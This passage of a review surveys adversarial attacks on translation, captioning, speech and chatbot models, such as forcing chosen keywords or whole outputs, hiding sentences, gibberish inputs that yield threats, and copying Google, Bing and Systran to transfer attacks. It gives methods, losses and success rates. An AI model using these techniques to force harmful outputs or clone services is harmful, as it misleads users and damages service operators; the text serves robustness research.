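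Seq2Sick's output in this example also contains "programmes" instead of "programme". The model may build the plural from two tokens, "programme" and "s". If so, a test for the token "programme" would count this output as a success.

### Changing the class of the whole translation

A keyword can appear in a translation without changing its message, as "programme" did. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) therefore took a different aim in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*. Their attack, ACT, tries to change the translation's class, for example from a positive film review to a negative one, while preserving the meaning of the English source.

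ACT is a black-box attack that adapts two existing attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and BAE, which replace words with close alternatives. TextFooler takes its alternatives from nearby embeddings, and BAE takes them from a language model. After each edit, ACT translates the new sentence and runs a classifier on the translation. It stops when another class's logit is at least 2 points higher than the original class's and the new translation has a BLEU score below 0.4 against the original translation.

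The BLEU condition guards against attacks that fool the classifier instead of the translator. In one example from an older attack, an altered review contains the phrase "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French translation is correct and just as gloomy, but the classifier labels it positive. To reduce this problem further, Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured success with a second classifier that played no part in the search.

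The table gives attack success rates for the English-French Marian model on two film review datasets, SST-2 and MR, and on AG's News, which has four topics. TransFool is an earlier untargeted attack by the same group, and the version of Seq2Sick used here is also untargeted.

| Attack | SST-2 | MR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick, untargeted | 2.14% | 3.80% | not successful |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 10.56% | 3.30% |
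| ACT with BAE | 38.08% | 31.64% | 7.58% |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% | 36.37% | 22.84% |

The older attacks changed the wording of the translations far more easily than their class, as expected, since they weren't designed to change the class. The study didn't test whether inserting a keyword such as "guerre" changes the class, so the low rates of class change don't apply directly to keyword attacks.

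Film reviews have only two classes, so any change of class is a change to the opposite one. With the four news topics, an attack can aim for any other class or for a chosen one. ACT's success rate was 22.84% when any other topic counted, but 11.20% when the translation had to be classified as "World" news.

Some of the examples are clear mistranslations. Replacing "irritating" with "distasteful" in a review of a cartoon made the German model output "geschmackvollsten" (most tasteful), the opposite of the source's meaning. In a news story about flight cuts in Chicago, the attack replaced "flights" with "boeing", and the French translation described cuts to 37 "sangliers" (wild boar).

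It is less clear how many successes were like this. According to a classifier, only 72% of the altered English reviews in SST-2 kept their original class. Some of the other 28% may have been translated correctly. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English to keep its class, the success rate fell from 40.23% to 33.92%.

They also had three volunteers judge the sentiment of each of 80 French translations from successful attacks. They report that the majority judgment matched "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)" 71.3% of the time. The dataset's labels describe the original reviews, so taken literally, 57 of the 80 translations kept their original sentiment and the attack had mostly fooled the classifier. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude the opposite, that most translations had the sentiment the classifier predicted. They may have meant agreement with the classifier, so the number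 of translations whose sentiment changed could be either 57 or 23.

### Hiding a sentence, and newer targets

In later work by the same group, *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) added a second sentence after the original and searched for a word to insert between them that would make the model omit the second sentence from its translation. For example, Marian translated a sentence about an outage on the NSA's website but omitted the second sentence, "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone."

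At each step, the search uses gradients to find 20 candidate words and uses GPT-2 to select the one that makes the whole text most fluent. The attack succeeds if the new translation is within five token edits of the translation of the first sentence alone. The table shows the success rates, including those for mBART50, a multilingual model.

| Sentence to hide | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
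|---|---|---|---|
| it's all fake | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| I planted the bomb | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| the secret code is HX532 | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| the revolution will begin at 6pm | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone | 58% | 14% | 58% |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that longer sentences were harder to hide. The five-edit limit may partly explain this. A French translation of "it's all fake" can be as short as "tout est faux", so the model could translate the whole sentence and the attack might still count as a success. But this can't have happened every time, because four extra tokens would lower the BLEU score of a 30-token translation to about 0.88, and the average for "it's all fake" was 0.96.

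The attack only has to make the model stop early, because the required output is a translation the model already gives for the first sentence. This is much easier than making the model write something unrelated to the source, even though the attacker specifies almost the entire output.

Multilingual training didn't protect mBART50 against these attacks. The success rate for hiding sentences averaged 71%, between the rates for Marian's French and German models. ACT with TextFooler also changed the class of 39.35% of mBART50's translations on SST-2, almost the same share as for Marian.

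Attacks on newer systems don't always aim for particular words. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels and tests its attack on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate. It measures success by how much the translation degrades. BLEU fell by up to 64%.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does aim for a chosen meaning, but in speech rather than text. It adds small disturbances to the audio input of Seamless, a multilingual speech translation model. Audio is continuous, like images, so the search doesn't need to round to real words. The attack exploits the shared space of meanings in which Seamless represents speech from different languages. Using more languages in the search made the disturbances work better for languages outside it.

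## Forcing a whole sentence

The strictest goal an attacker can set is to make a model write one exact sentence. Cheng and colleagues think sequence models can't produce some sentences. But Show-and-Fool, the image captioning attack from which they took their keyword loss, produced the attacker's exact caption for 95.8% of images.

### Dictating a caption

Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning model in which a convolutional network encodes the image and an LSTM decoder writes the caption. They took 1,000 photos from MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned images, and gave each a random target caption. For a photo of a stop sign, the target was "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

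The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels and minimises

$$c \sum_t \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(s_t)}\right\} + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the $t$-th word of the target caption. The sum is Seq2Sick's non-overlapping loss with the difference reversed, so minimizing it raises the scores of the words $s_t$ instead of lowering them. The second term keeps the change to the image small.

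While calculating the loss, the attacker feeds the decoder the words of the target caption. If each target word has the highest logit given the target words before it, greedy decoding will reproduce the whole caption. The decoder outputs "A" first, takes "A" as its next input, then outputs "brown", and so on.

The weight $c$ starts at 1 and increases tenfold until the attack succeeds. The attacker then tries values in between to find a smaller change that still works. Each run of 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per image.

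| Goal | Success | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |

The size is the length of $\delta$, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. If the image has 299 by 299 pixels, the standard resolution for this encoder, a length of 2.213 means a typical change of about half a level on the usual 256-level brightness scale, which is too small for anyone to see.

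Forcing an exact caption was about as easy as forcing three keywords, and it took a smaller change to the image. The attacker knows the decoder's inputs in advance, which isn't the case in a keyword attack. The extra words may also add little difficulty, because once a captioning model has written "A woman brushing her", hardly any change to the image is needed to make it continue with "teeth".

Many of the failures were near misses. In the 4.2% of cases where the exact caption didn't appear, the model's five most probable captions had an average BLEU score of 0.25 to 0.42 against the target, depending on $c$. When the three-keyword attack failed at the highest weight, every caption still contained at least one of the keywords.

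Chen and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could target the encoder alone. They altered 800 images so that the encoder, used as a classifier, always chose a particular wrong label. Depending on the method, only 22.4% or 34.5% of the resulting captions contained a word for that label or for a broader category it belongs to. They conclude that captioning models are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, but an attack that used the decoder's logits succeeded almost every time. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a change designed for the classifier's output often has little effect on the decoder's.

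The exact wording also didn't transfer well to another model. An image that made Show-and-Tell write "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" made Show-Attend-and-Tell, a similar model with attention, write "A man on a surfboard in the air". The second model's captions reached a BLEU score of at most 0.245 against the target, and this required image changes about ten times as large as the average in the table. Part of the mismatch is a difference in style, since the two models' captions for unaltered photos have a BLEU score of only 0.352 against each other.

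### Easier inputs or easier targets?

Going from one keyword to three lowered the success rate by about 1 percentage point for images, but by 57 to 62 points for summaries and 30 for translations in Seq2Sick's tests. Both attacks use nearly the same loss against LSTM decoders, so the type of input is a likely cause of the difference. Pixel values are discrete, as words are, but neighbouring brightness levels look the same, so an attack can make much smaller changes to an image than to a sentence.

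However, the two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Show-and-Fool | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Where the keywords came from | One caption that the model had written for another image | Random draws from the output vocabulary |
| Output | Captions of everyday photos | Headlines or German sentences |
| Limit on edits | A penalty that the attacker weakens until the attack works | A penalty of fixed strength |
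| Success with three keywords | 96.0% | 37.4% to 69.6% |

The source of the keywords probably matters. "Dog", "cat" and "frisbee" fit easily into one caption, and the model wrote "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee" for a photo of a cake. The random words that Seq2Sick uses rarely fit together so well.

The target captions were also ones that the model had written for other photos. Chen and colleagues chose them because a captioning model can only write the kinds of sentences it has learned. Their example is a model that never saw a passive sentence in training and therefore can't write one. The experiment found that an image producing the target caption nearly always exists very close to an unrelated photo, but it didn't test sentences that the model would never write by itself.

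### Dictating a transcript

Attackers have also forced whole sentences from speech recognisers, which take another kind of continuous input. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the chosen transcript.

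The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Each extra letter in the target required about 0.1 decibels more noise, so a transcript 50 letters longer needs noise with a peak about 1.8 times as high. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and Carlini and Wagner suggest this is because the attacker can silence the sounds that aren't needed instead of creating new ones. Making the recogniser write nothing was easier than making it write a particular sentence.

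The attacks could even get classical music transcribed as chosen sentences, with noise 20 decibels below the music. But they stopped working after the audio was played through a speaker and recorded again. An improved loss lowered the noise to 38 decibels below the recording, but guaranteed the exact target transcript only under greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical.

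DeepSpeech is a poor stand-in for a translation model, however, because it doesn't use the letters it has already chosen to predict the next ones. It computes a probability for every letter in each fiftieth of a second of audio, and a separate step merges repeated letters and removes blanks. An attacker can therefore change one part of the transcript without making it a likely continuation of the part before.

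In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Lingvo, a speech recognition model closer in design to translation models. It is an encoder-decoder model with attention and an LSTM decoder. They used 1,000 audiobook clips and took the target sentences from the transcripts of other clips. Again, every attack produced the exact target sentence. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without an error.

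The attack adds noise mainly at frequencies where louder sounds in the recording cover it. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the altered clips and 19% of the originals, a difference that could be due to chance.

These targets were sentences from books, so dictation doesn't depend on reusing text a model has already produced. They were still ordinary English of the kind Lingvo was trained to transcribe. Qin and colleagues also kept each target about as long as the original transcript, because they considered it unrealistic to turn a 10-word clip into a 20-word sentence.

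### One chatbot, two kinds of input

Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from discrete input requires attacking the same model with both discrete and continuous input. He and Glass did this with a chatbot, a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention that they trained on technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They used greedy decoding and three lists of target replies: 500 generated by the model, 1,000 malicious ones written by hand, such as "shut up", and 500 strings of random common words.

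In the continuous tests, the attacker could feed the model any vectors as word embeddings, or blends of several words. In the discrete test, the input had to consist of real words. At each position in turn, the search used the gradient to pick the 100 most promising words, tried each one and kept the best. It made up to 50 passes over the input from each of ten random starting points.

| Target replies | Any vectors | Blends of words | Blends rounded to real words | Search over real words |
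|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 95% | 63.4% | 0% | 82.8% |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Random words | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0% |

When the targets were the model's own replies, requiring real words lowered the success rate only from 95% to 82.8%. The choice of target made a much bigger difference. Even when the attacker could use any input vectors, it could force only 7.2% of the malicious replies. A good search can overcome most of the difficulty of discrete input, but a bad one can make a model look far more robust than it is. Rounding the vectors to real words only at the end of the search failed every time, as it did in Seq2Sick's tests on 100 news sentences.

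The results also suggest why Seq2Sick has trouble with three keywords. He and Glass think the decoder works much like a language model and that this may prevent ungrammatical output. Three random keywords pose a milder version of the same problem, because the decoder has to produce a sentence in which all three are likely.

Some sentences are impossible to force. The chatbot takes inputs of up to 15 words and produces outputs of up to 20, from a vocabulary of 30,000, so there are far more possible outputs than inputs. Greedy decoding gives exactly one output for each input, so fewer than one in $10^{22}$ possible outputs can ever appear. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, so this limit alone doesn't protect anyone. In a small artificial task, He and Glass tried every possible input, and none made the model produce a sentence from their malicious list.

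A model's possible outputs depend on its training data and on how it picks words. A second chatbot, trained on film subtitles with plenty of insults, wrote up to 6.6% of the malicious replies under greedy decoding. For 16.7% of the malicious replies, the search found an input that made the Ubuntu chatbot give every word at least the probability of an average word in a real reply, though the chatbot never ranked all the words first. Such a reply could appear if the chatbot drew words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do.

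In one respect, it should be easier to force a chosen sentence from a translation model than from a chatbot. A chatbot often falls back on a few stock replies, but a translation model has to be able to produce almost any sentence, because someone may submit its equivalent in the other language. An attacker who wants "The bank closes at noon" can submit "Die Bank schließt mittags". It is harder to get that output from a source that still looks like "Die Polizei hilft ihm heute". The chatbot experiment can't measure this difficulty, because its inputs didn't have to resemble any given text.

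### Nonsense with the right translation

Chaturvedi, KP and Garain (2019), in *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs*, dropped the requirement that the source stay close to the original. They replaced as many words in an English sentence as they could without changing its translation. In one example, they changed "Is it something about the light?" to "Is Bald passage about the light?", and a transformer translated both as "Geht es um das Licht?" (Is it about the light?).

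The search maximises the probability of the original translation. It goes through the source up to five times and does the following at each step:

1. Pick the token whose embedding has the smallest gradient, because changing it should affect the translation least.
2. Put an equal blend of all allowed words in its place, and adjust their weights by gradient descent until one word clearly dominates or 1,000 steps have passed.
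3. Insert the word with the highest weight if the loss stays below a set limit.

This method selects a real word at one position before moving to the next, unlike the rounding that failed for the chatbot. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it on 500 sentences from TED talks, with models that used beam search. The last column of the table covers all 500 sentences, including those whose translation changed.

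| Model | Target language | Translation unchanged | Average share of the source replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | German | 67.8% | 58% |
| LSTM | French | 70.8% | 61% |
| Transformer | German | 61.6% | 41% |
| Transformer | French | 64.8% | 36% |

When they instead chose the replacement words with HotFlip's gradient estimate, the translation stayed the same in only 32 to 45% of cases, although the search replaced less of the source, 19 to 22% for the LSTMs and 23 to 26% for the transformers.

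This reverses the problem that Seq2Sick tries to solve. The output is fixed and the model already produces it, so each replacement in the source only has to leave the output unchanged, and the source can lose its meaning. An attacker could use this method to make the model output a chosen sentence by translating that sentence into English and then scrambling the English. That might hide the message from someone reading the source, but it wouldn't turn another person's innocent text into the attacker's sentence.

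An unchanged translation isn't always a mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar" should have the same translation in a language without gender markers or a continuous tense. To check for such cases, they gave the original and altered sentences to other models. For the English-German transformer under attack, the two translations had a BLEU score of 88.55 against each other. An LSTM's German translations of the same pairs scored only 20.63, so most of the altered sentences worked only on the transformer.

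Even so, some altered sources keep more of the original meaning than they seem to. "There are many, many problems out there" became "look numerous supported stays behold problems hundred there", and the French translation still meant that there are many problems. The altered source contains "numerous" and "problems", so the model arguably translated the only message in it. It is also unclear how such a string should be translated, and Chaturvedi and colleagues mention the lack of correct translations as an obstacle to training models against the attack.

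In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) later used a gradient-guided search to find gibberish prompts that make a large language model write a chosen, coherent text. Success depended on the target text's length and perplexity, which fits the Ubuntu chatbot's results with random words. Harmful texts were no harder to force than harmless ones, whereas the chatbot never wrote a malicious reply to an input of real words. The training data may explain the difference, since large language models learn from a much wider range of text than the chatbot's technical support conversations.

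## Forced errors on Google, Bing and Systran

Most of the attacks described so far need a model's gradients, but Google, Bing and Systran return only a finished translation. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues got around this by training their own copy of each service on the service's translations. They searched for harmful edits on the copy, where they had full access, and then submitted the altered sentences to the real service. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built on.

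### Copying a translation service

To copy a translation service's model, the attacker submits many ordinary sentences, saves the translations and trains a new model on the pairs. The service doesn't reveal its logits or probabilities, so the copy learns only from the text. The attacker also doesn't know the service's network architecture or training data.

Wallace and colleagues first tested how much this matters by copying their own German-English transformer, which they had trained on TED talks. The last column of the table gives the BLEU score between the copy's translations and the original's.

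| Model | BLEU on TED talks | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 34.6 | |
| Copy with the same design and sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Copy with other sentences, three times as many | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Copy with a convolutional network | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Copy with both differences | 33.8 | 63.2 |

For comparison, two transformers trained on the same data from different random starting values had an overlap of 62.1. Even the copy whose design and kind of text both differed from the original's was slightly closer to the original than these two were to each other. A copy that used the same sentences as the original could learn faster, probably because a model's translations are simpler than human ones.

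Wallace and colleagues submitted about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14's training data to the real services and trained a large transformer on each service's German translations.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, BLEU on news | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy, BLEU on news | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Service, BLEU on TED talks | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy, BLEU on TED talks | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
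| Overlap between copy and service, on news | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The copies came within 0.6 points of the services on news and within 0.9 on TED talks. Copying also worked for Nepali to English, where there is much less training data. Google scored 22.1, its copy scored 22.0, and the best public system scored 15.1.

At official prices, translating all the English sentences would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker could instead submit them through a service's free web page in 6,207 machine hours, for about $10 on the cheapest cloud servers. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

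For an attacker, a copy's overlap with the service's translations matters more than its quality, because two equally good translators can make different mistakes. The overlaps of 65.6 to 69.0 are high, but the copies still worded many translations differently from the services, so an edit that barely works on a copy may fail on the service.

### Flipping a word to its opposite

The main test was the targeted flip, a form of push attack that replaces whole source tokens until the chosen word appears in the translation. Like the character attacks, it uses gradients to rank possible edits. It then runs the copy on each of the 50 top-ranked candidates at every position, measures the true loss, and makes the single replacement with the lowest loss. A sentence of 25 tokens requires 1,250 such runs for each replacement. Wallace and colleagues report that trying at least ten candidates per position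 was critical to strong results, so the top-ranked token must often have been a poor choice.

They tested the attack on 200 English news sentences. In each German translation, they picked a random word that had an antonym in a German dictionary database, and tried to flip the word to that antonym.

An attacker could flip "groß" (big) to "klein" (small) simply by changing "big" to "small" in the English, but the new translation would be correct. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred the search from inserting the target word or any of its synonyms listed in English and German dictionary databases. They needed the German database because the copies used one vocabulary for both languages, so the search could put German words into an English sentence.

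This rule addresses a weakness of Seq2Sick, which could get "police" into a summary by putting "detectives" into the source. The rule would still miss "tiny" if the databases didn't list it as a synonym of "small". The search could also replace "big" with a phrase that implies smallness without naming it.

| Service | Flips that worked on the copy | Source tokens changed | Transfer rate | Flips that worked on the service (arithmetic) |
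|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | about 18% |

The copies were easy to attack. A flip counts as a success even if the rest of the translation changes, unlike in the push attacks of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Antonyms may also be easier targets than most words, since pairs such as "rise" and "fall" appear in similar sentences and a model may assign both a reasonable probability.

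Wallace and colleagues don't report the last column, which multiplies the success rate on the copy by the transfer rate. It assumes, as they state, that the transfer rate is a share of the attacks that worked on the copy. The reported rates don't quite fit that definition. On Google's copy, 175 of the 200 flips worked, and no whole number out of 175 comes to 22.0%, since 38 is 21.7% and 39 is 22.3%. The rates for Bing and Systran have the same problem. All three rates do fit as shares of the full 200 sentences, as 44, 24 and 46 successes. If the rates are shares of all 200, the attack worked on the services 22%, 12% and 23% of the time.

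Most of the attacks that worked on a copy failed on the service. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants one particular sentence mistranslated has about a one in five chance on Google. Someone who wants any embarrassing error can try other sentences, checking the service's translation each time, and at a 19% success rate would need about five on average.

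### From 102°F to 22°C

The clearest example is the English sentence "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" Google translated the temperature correctly as 100 °F. Wallace and colleagues chose "22°C" as the target, and the search changed "100" to "102". Google then translated the temperature as over 22 °C.

The German translation changes 102°F, which is about 38.9°C, to 22°C (about 71.6°F), turning dangerous heat into a comfortable room temperature. A correct translation could have kept "102 °F" or converted it to about 39 °C, so this is clearly a valid adversarial example. Human translators often convert units, and Google's model may have learned from them to write Celsius without learning the conversion.

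The altered sentence is also normal English, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it. Anyone reporting a temperature of 102°F could have run into the same error without an attacker. Most edits in this literature are much easier to spot.

Wallace and colleagues picked this sentence by hand, outside the antonym test, so it doesn't show how often flips are this harmful. They also give an example from Systran. After they altered a sentence about "feeling grey" that Hong Kong had joined China, Systran's translation used "froh" (happy) instead of "grau" (gray). They don't report having people check how many of the other flips made the translation wrong.

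### Nonsense that comes out as a threat

The second attack, malicious nonsense, starts from a sentence such as "I will kill you" and its translation. The search replaces as many source tokens as it can without changing the translation, similar to the method Chaturvedi and colleagues used in 2019. For example, Google translated an English string ending in "tobobombier the Laaand" as "Ich werde das Land bombardieren" (I will bomb the country). An attacker could use such strings to make a service produce offensive text and embarrass the company that runs it.

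| Service | Inputs altered without changing the copy's translation | Source tokens changed | Transfer rate | Attacks that worked on the service (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | about 15% |
| Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | about 13% |
| Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | about 10% |

Wallace and colleagues measured these rates on the same 200 news sentences as the flips, not on threats, despite the attack's name. If the transfer rates are again shares of all 200 sentences, the last column should be 17.5%, 14.5% and 11.0%.

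A change of 29 to 37% leaves about two thirds of the source in place, so some of the altered sentences may have kept their original meaning. In the bombing example, an English reader can probably still tell what the writer wants to do to the "Laaand". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the search could find a paraphrase, but say that this rarely happened. They also note that a language model could detect this kind of attack because the source is ungrammatical.

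It is also unclear what output from the service counted as a successful transfer. A copy and its service often word a translation differently even when the source is unaltered, so requiring the service to match the copy's wording exactly would by itself have made many attacks fail. The test was easier if the service's own translation only had to stay unchanged.

### How much the copy helped

An attacker might not need a copy, since some attacks transfer between unrelated models. To check this, Wallace and colleagues built attacks on a transformer trained on WMT14 with human translations instead of Google's. These attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time, "about half as often" as the attacks from the copy. The copy and this transformer had the same architecture and were trained on the same English sentences, so this is good evidence that learning from Google's translations helped.

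The paper doesn't state which attack was used for this comparison. The wording fits malicious nonsense, whose 17.5% rate is twice 8.8%, better than flips, whose 22.0% rate is two and a half times 8.8%. The comparison also covers only Google. In a separate experiment, attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two small transformers trained on different halves of the TED data. That is about the rate for nonsense on Systran, although the models and texts were different. The copies of Bing and Systran may therefore have raised the success rate less than Google's did.

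Attacks built on a closer copy didn't reliably transfer better. Systran's copy had the highest overlap with its service and Google's had the lowest, but for nonsense attacks Google had the highest transfer rate and Systran the lowest. For flips, Google and Systran had nearly equal rates, and Bing's was much lower. Three services are too few to establish a pattern, but the mismatch may arise because the overlap scores come from ordinary news, and a copy can match a service on news while handling garbled text quite differently.

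### Phrases that work on any sentence

The attacks above need a new search for every sentence. Wallace and colleagues also looked for universal phrases, which an attacker can add to any text. They started with seven random tokens at the end of the input and improved them with gradients averaged over many sentences.

The first phrase, meant to ruin the translation, was the German word "Siehe" (see) repeated seven times. With this phrase at the end of the input, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of only 5.46 against its translations without it. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so nearly all of the drop came from the choice of tokens. In one example with a longer run of "Siehe", a remark that machine translation was now superhuman became German sentences about manuscripts coming to the foreground.

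The second phrase was meant to make the service drop the phrase and everything after it. It mixed German and English words with fragments, beginning with "kostenfrei übrigens categories". Wallace and colleagues combined ten harmless openings, such as a sentence about tennis, with ten endings, such as "the secret code is HX532". In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing dropped the phrase and the ending or left only punctuation in their place.

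Sadrizadeh and colleagues later hid some of the same messages, but they searched for a new word for each text. A universal phrase is more practical because the attacker can search once and share the result. However, the 100 combinations reuse the same ten openings and ten endings, so they are a weaker test than 100 unrelated texts. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how often Bing dropped an ending after random tokens.

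As a defence, they proposed that a service sometimes return a slightly different translation, which it picks from 100 alternatives to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. In a test on their own models, this cut the transfer rate of nonsense attacks from 38% to as little as 27%, but made translations somewhat worse and slower to produce.

### The services since 2020

All of these attacks worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on April 30. They reported the problems to the three companies and deleted their copies of the systems, along with the data used to build them. Their attack code is public, but anyone repeating the test has to build new copies, and the services have since changed.

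Google has changed the most. It announced that it was bringing translation built with Gemini, its large language model, to Search and to the Translate app and website, a step that Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) dates to December 2025. The rollout began in the United States and India with translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including German. Elsewhere, the older system stayed in use for longer. 石井's *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (2026), on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream, reported in mid-September that the Android app in Japan had begun offering a choice between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one.

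Businesses that pay to use Google's translation API still get a conventional neural translation model by default. Google Cloud describes this model as an updated version of Google's original one and offers a Gemini-based model as an alternative. The same English sentence can therefore go to quite different models, depending on where and how someone submits it.

Azure Translator, Microsoft's paid service, has a similar arrangement. It uses neural machine translation by default, according to Microsoft (2026), but customers can choose a large language model such as GPT-5.4. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) recommends weighing cost, speed and quality, and describes conventional models as the common choice for fast, real-time translation. The public Bing Translator page may use different settings.

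ChapsVision, Systran's current maker, still advertises its own neural engine. In *Secure AI Translation*, the company also says that large language models power its wider platform, but it doesn't name any.

*Translate your gibberish* (2023) later tested a related attack on Google, DeepL and Yandex. Its search needs no gradients, so it does not need a copy of each system to compute them on. It found nonsense inputs that led to wrong or offensive translations between Russian and English. This suggests that the weakness behind malicious nonsense was not limited to the services of 2020 or to German, but the study came out before Google moved its app to Gemini.

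*Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (2022) replaced words and phrases with paraphrases to worsen the output of eight translation systems, some of them English-German. Attacks that succeeded on one system seldom worked on others, which fits the 8.8% that an ordinary model achieved against Google. Attacks built on several systems at once looked more promising. An attacker who can copy one service for the price of some cloud computing could copy several and look for edits that work on all of them.

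## How many successes were real mistranslations

Seq2Sick's success rates include cases where the model made no error, such as writing "police" for "detectives". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to count such cases in translation. They conclude that earlier studies largely overestimated the success of targeted attacks.

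### An assumption about the altered source

Studies of targeted attacks usually judge the new translation against the original sentence. An attack counts as a success if the new translation includes a word that doesn't belong in a translation of the original, or omits one that does. This is fair only if the altered source still means the same thing as the original. Wu and colleagues call this condition the label-preserving assumption, where the label is the correct translation.

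Wu and colleagues give two examples of attacks that count as successes under the usual rules but that they call invalid. In the first, the attacker wants the Chinese word 睡觉 (sleep) to appear in a translation. The search adds "sleeping" to the English, and the model translates it as 睡觉. In the second, the attacker wants 工作 (work) to disappear. The search replaces "working" with "slept", so the model correctly leaves out 工作.

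In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Michel, Li and colleagues stated the general principle that an adversarial edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They added that a study of keyword attacks could apply this principle by checking that the source contains no translation of the keyword, which is close to what Wu and colleagues later did.

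### Counting invalid successes

Wu and colleagues attacked an English-to-Chinese transformer on the 1,418 sentence pairs of WMT20, a standard news test set. Each attack had one target word per sentence. They inserted words with Seq2Sick and removed them with the targeted flips of Wallace and colleagues. They also tried a version of TextFooler that uses gradients to decide which words to replace first, and a baseline that replaces 30% of the source tokens at random.

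To find the invalid successes, the researchers looked up each target word in an English-Chinese dictionary. An insertion is invalid if the altered English contains a dictionary translation of the word and the original contained none. A removal is invalid if the original contained one and the altered English contains none.

| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid share of successes | Valid successes (arithmetic) |
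|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Insert a word | TextFooler | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Insert a word | Random replacement | 0% | none to check | 0% |
| Remove a word | Targeted flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |

The last column multiplies each success rate by the share of successes that passed the dictionary check. Wu and colleagues don't report this column. For Seq2Sick, the percentages correspond to 839 successes, of which 371 were invalid. That leaves 468 of the 1,418 sentences.

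Removing a word evidently doesn't require a targeted attack, since random replacement did it in more than half of the sentences, more often than targeted flips did. Most of the random removals were invalid, and multiplying the two rates gives invalid removals in about 34.5% of all sentences. Chance alone would produce roughly this rate. If each source token has a 30% chance of replacement, a one-token word disappears 30% of the time, and a two-token word loses at least one token 51% of the time. A removal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

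Random replacement still scores higher than targeted flips after the dictionary check, at 19.4% compared with 14.7%. But it rewrites far more of the sentence, so the higher score doesn't make it the better attack. In a later test on the same transformer, targeted flips changed only about 7% of the source.

For insertion, by contrast, luck can't explain Seq2Sick's 468 remaining successes, because random replacement never produced the keyword in any of its three runs. TextFooler, which replaces words only with close alternatives, inserted the keyword in just 12 sentences. An attack seems able to insert a keyword only if it can bring unrelated words into the source, which also lets it add a translation of the keyword.

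### What the dictionary gets wrong

The dictionary check misses some invalid successes. An English-Chinese dictionary probably doesn't list "detectives" or "cops" under every Chinese word for police, so an attack that relied on such a word could pass as valid. The check may also miss different forms of the same word. If the dictionary lists "sleep" and the altered sentence contains "slept", a simple comparison finds no match. Wu and colleagues don't state whether they reduced words to their basic forms first.

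For removals, the check also ignores synonyms in the output. Suppose the model switches from 工作 to 上班, which also means to be at work. The translation may be fine, but the removal counts as valid because 工作 is gone from the output and "working" is still in the English input.

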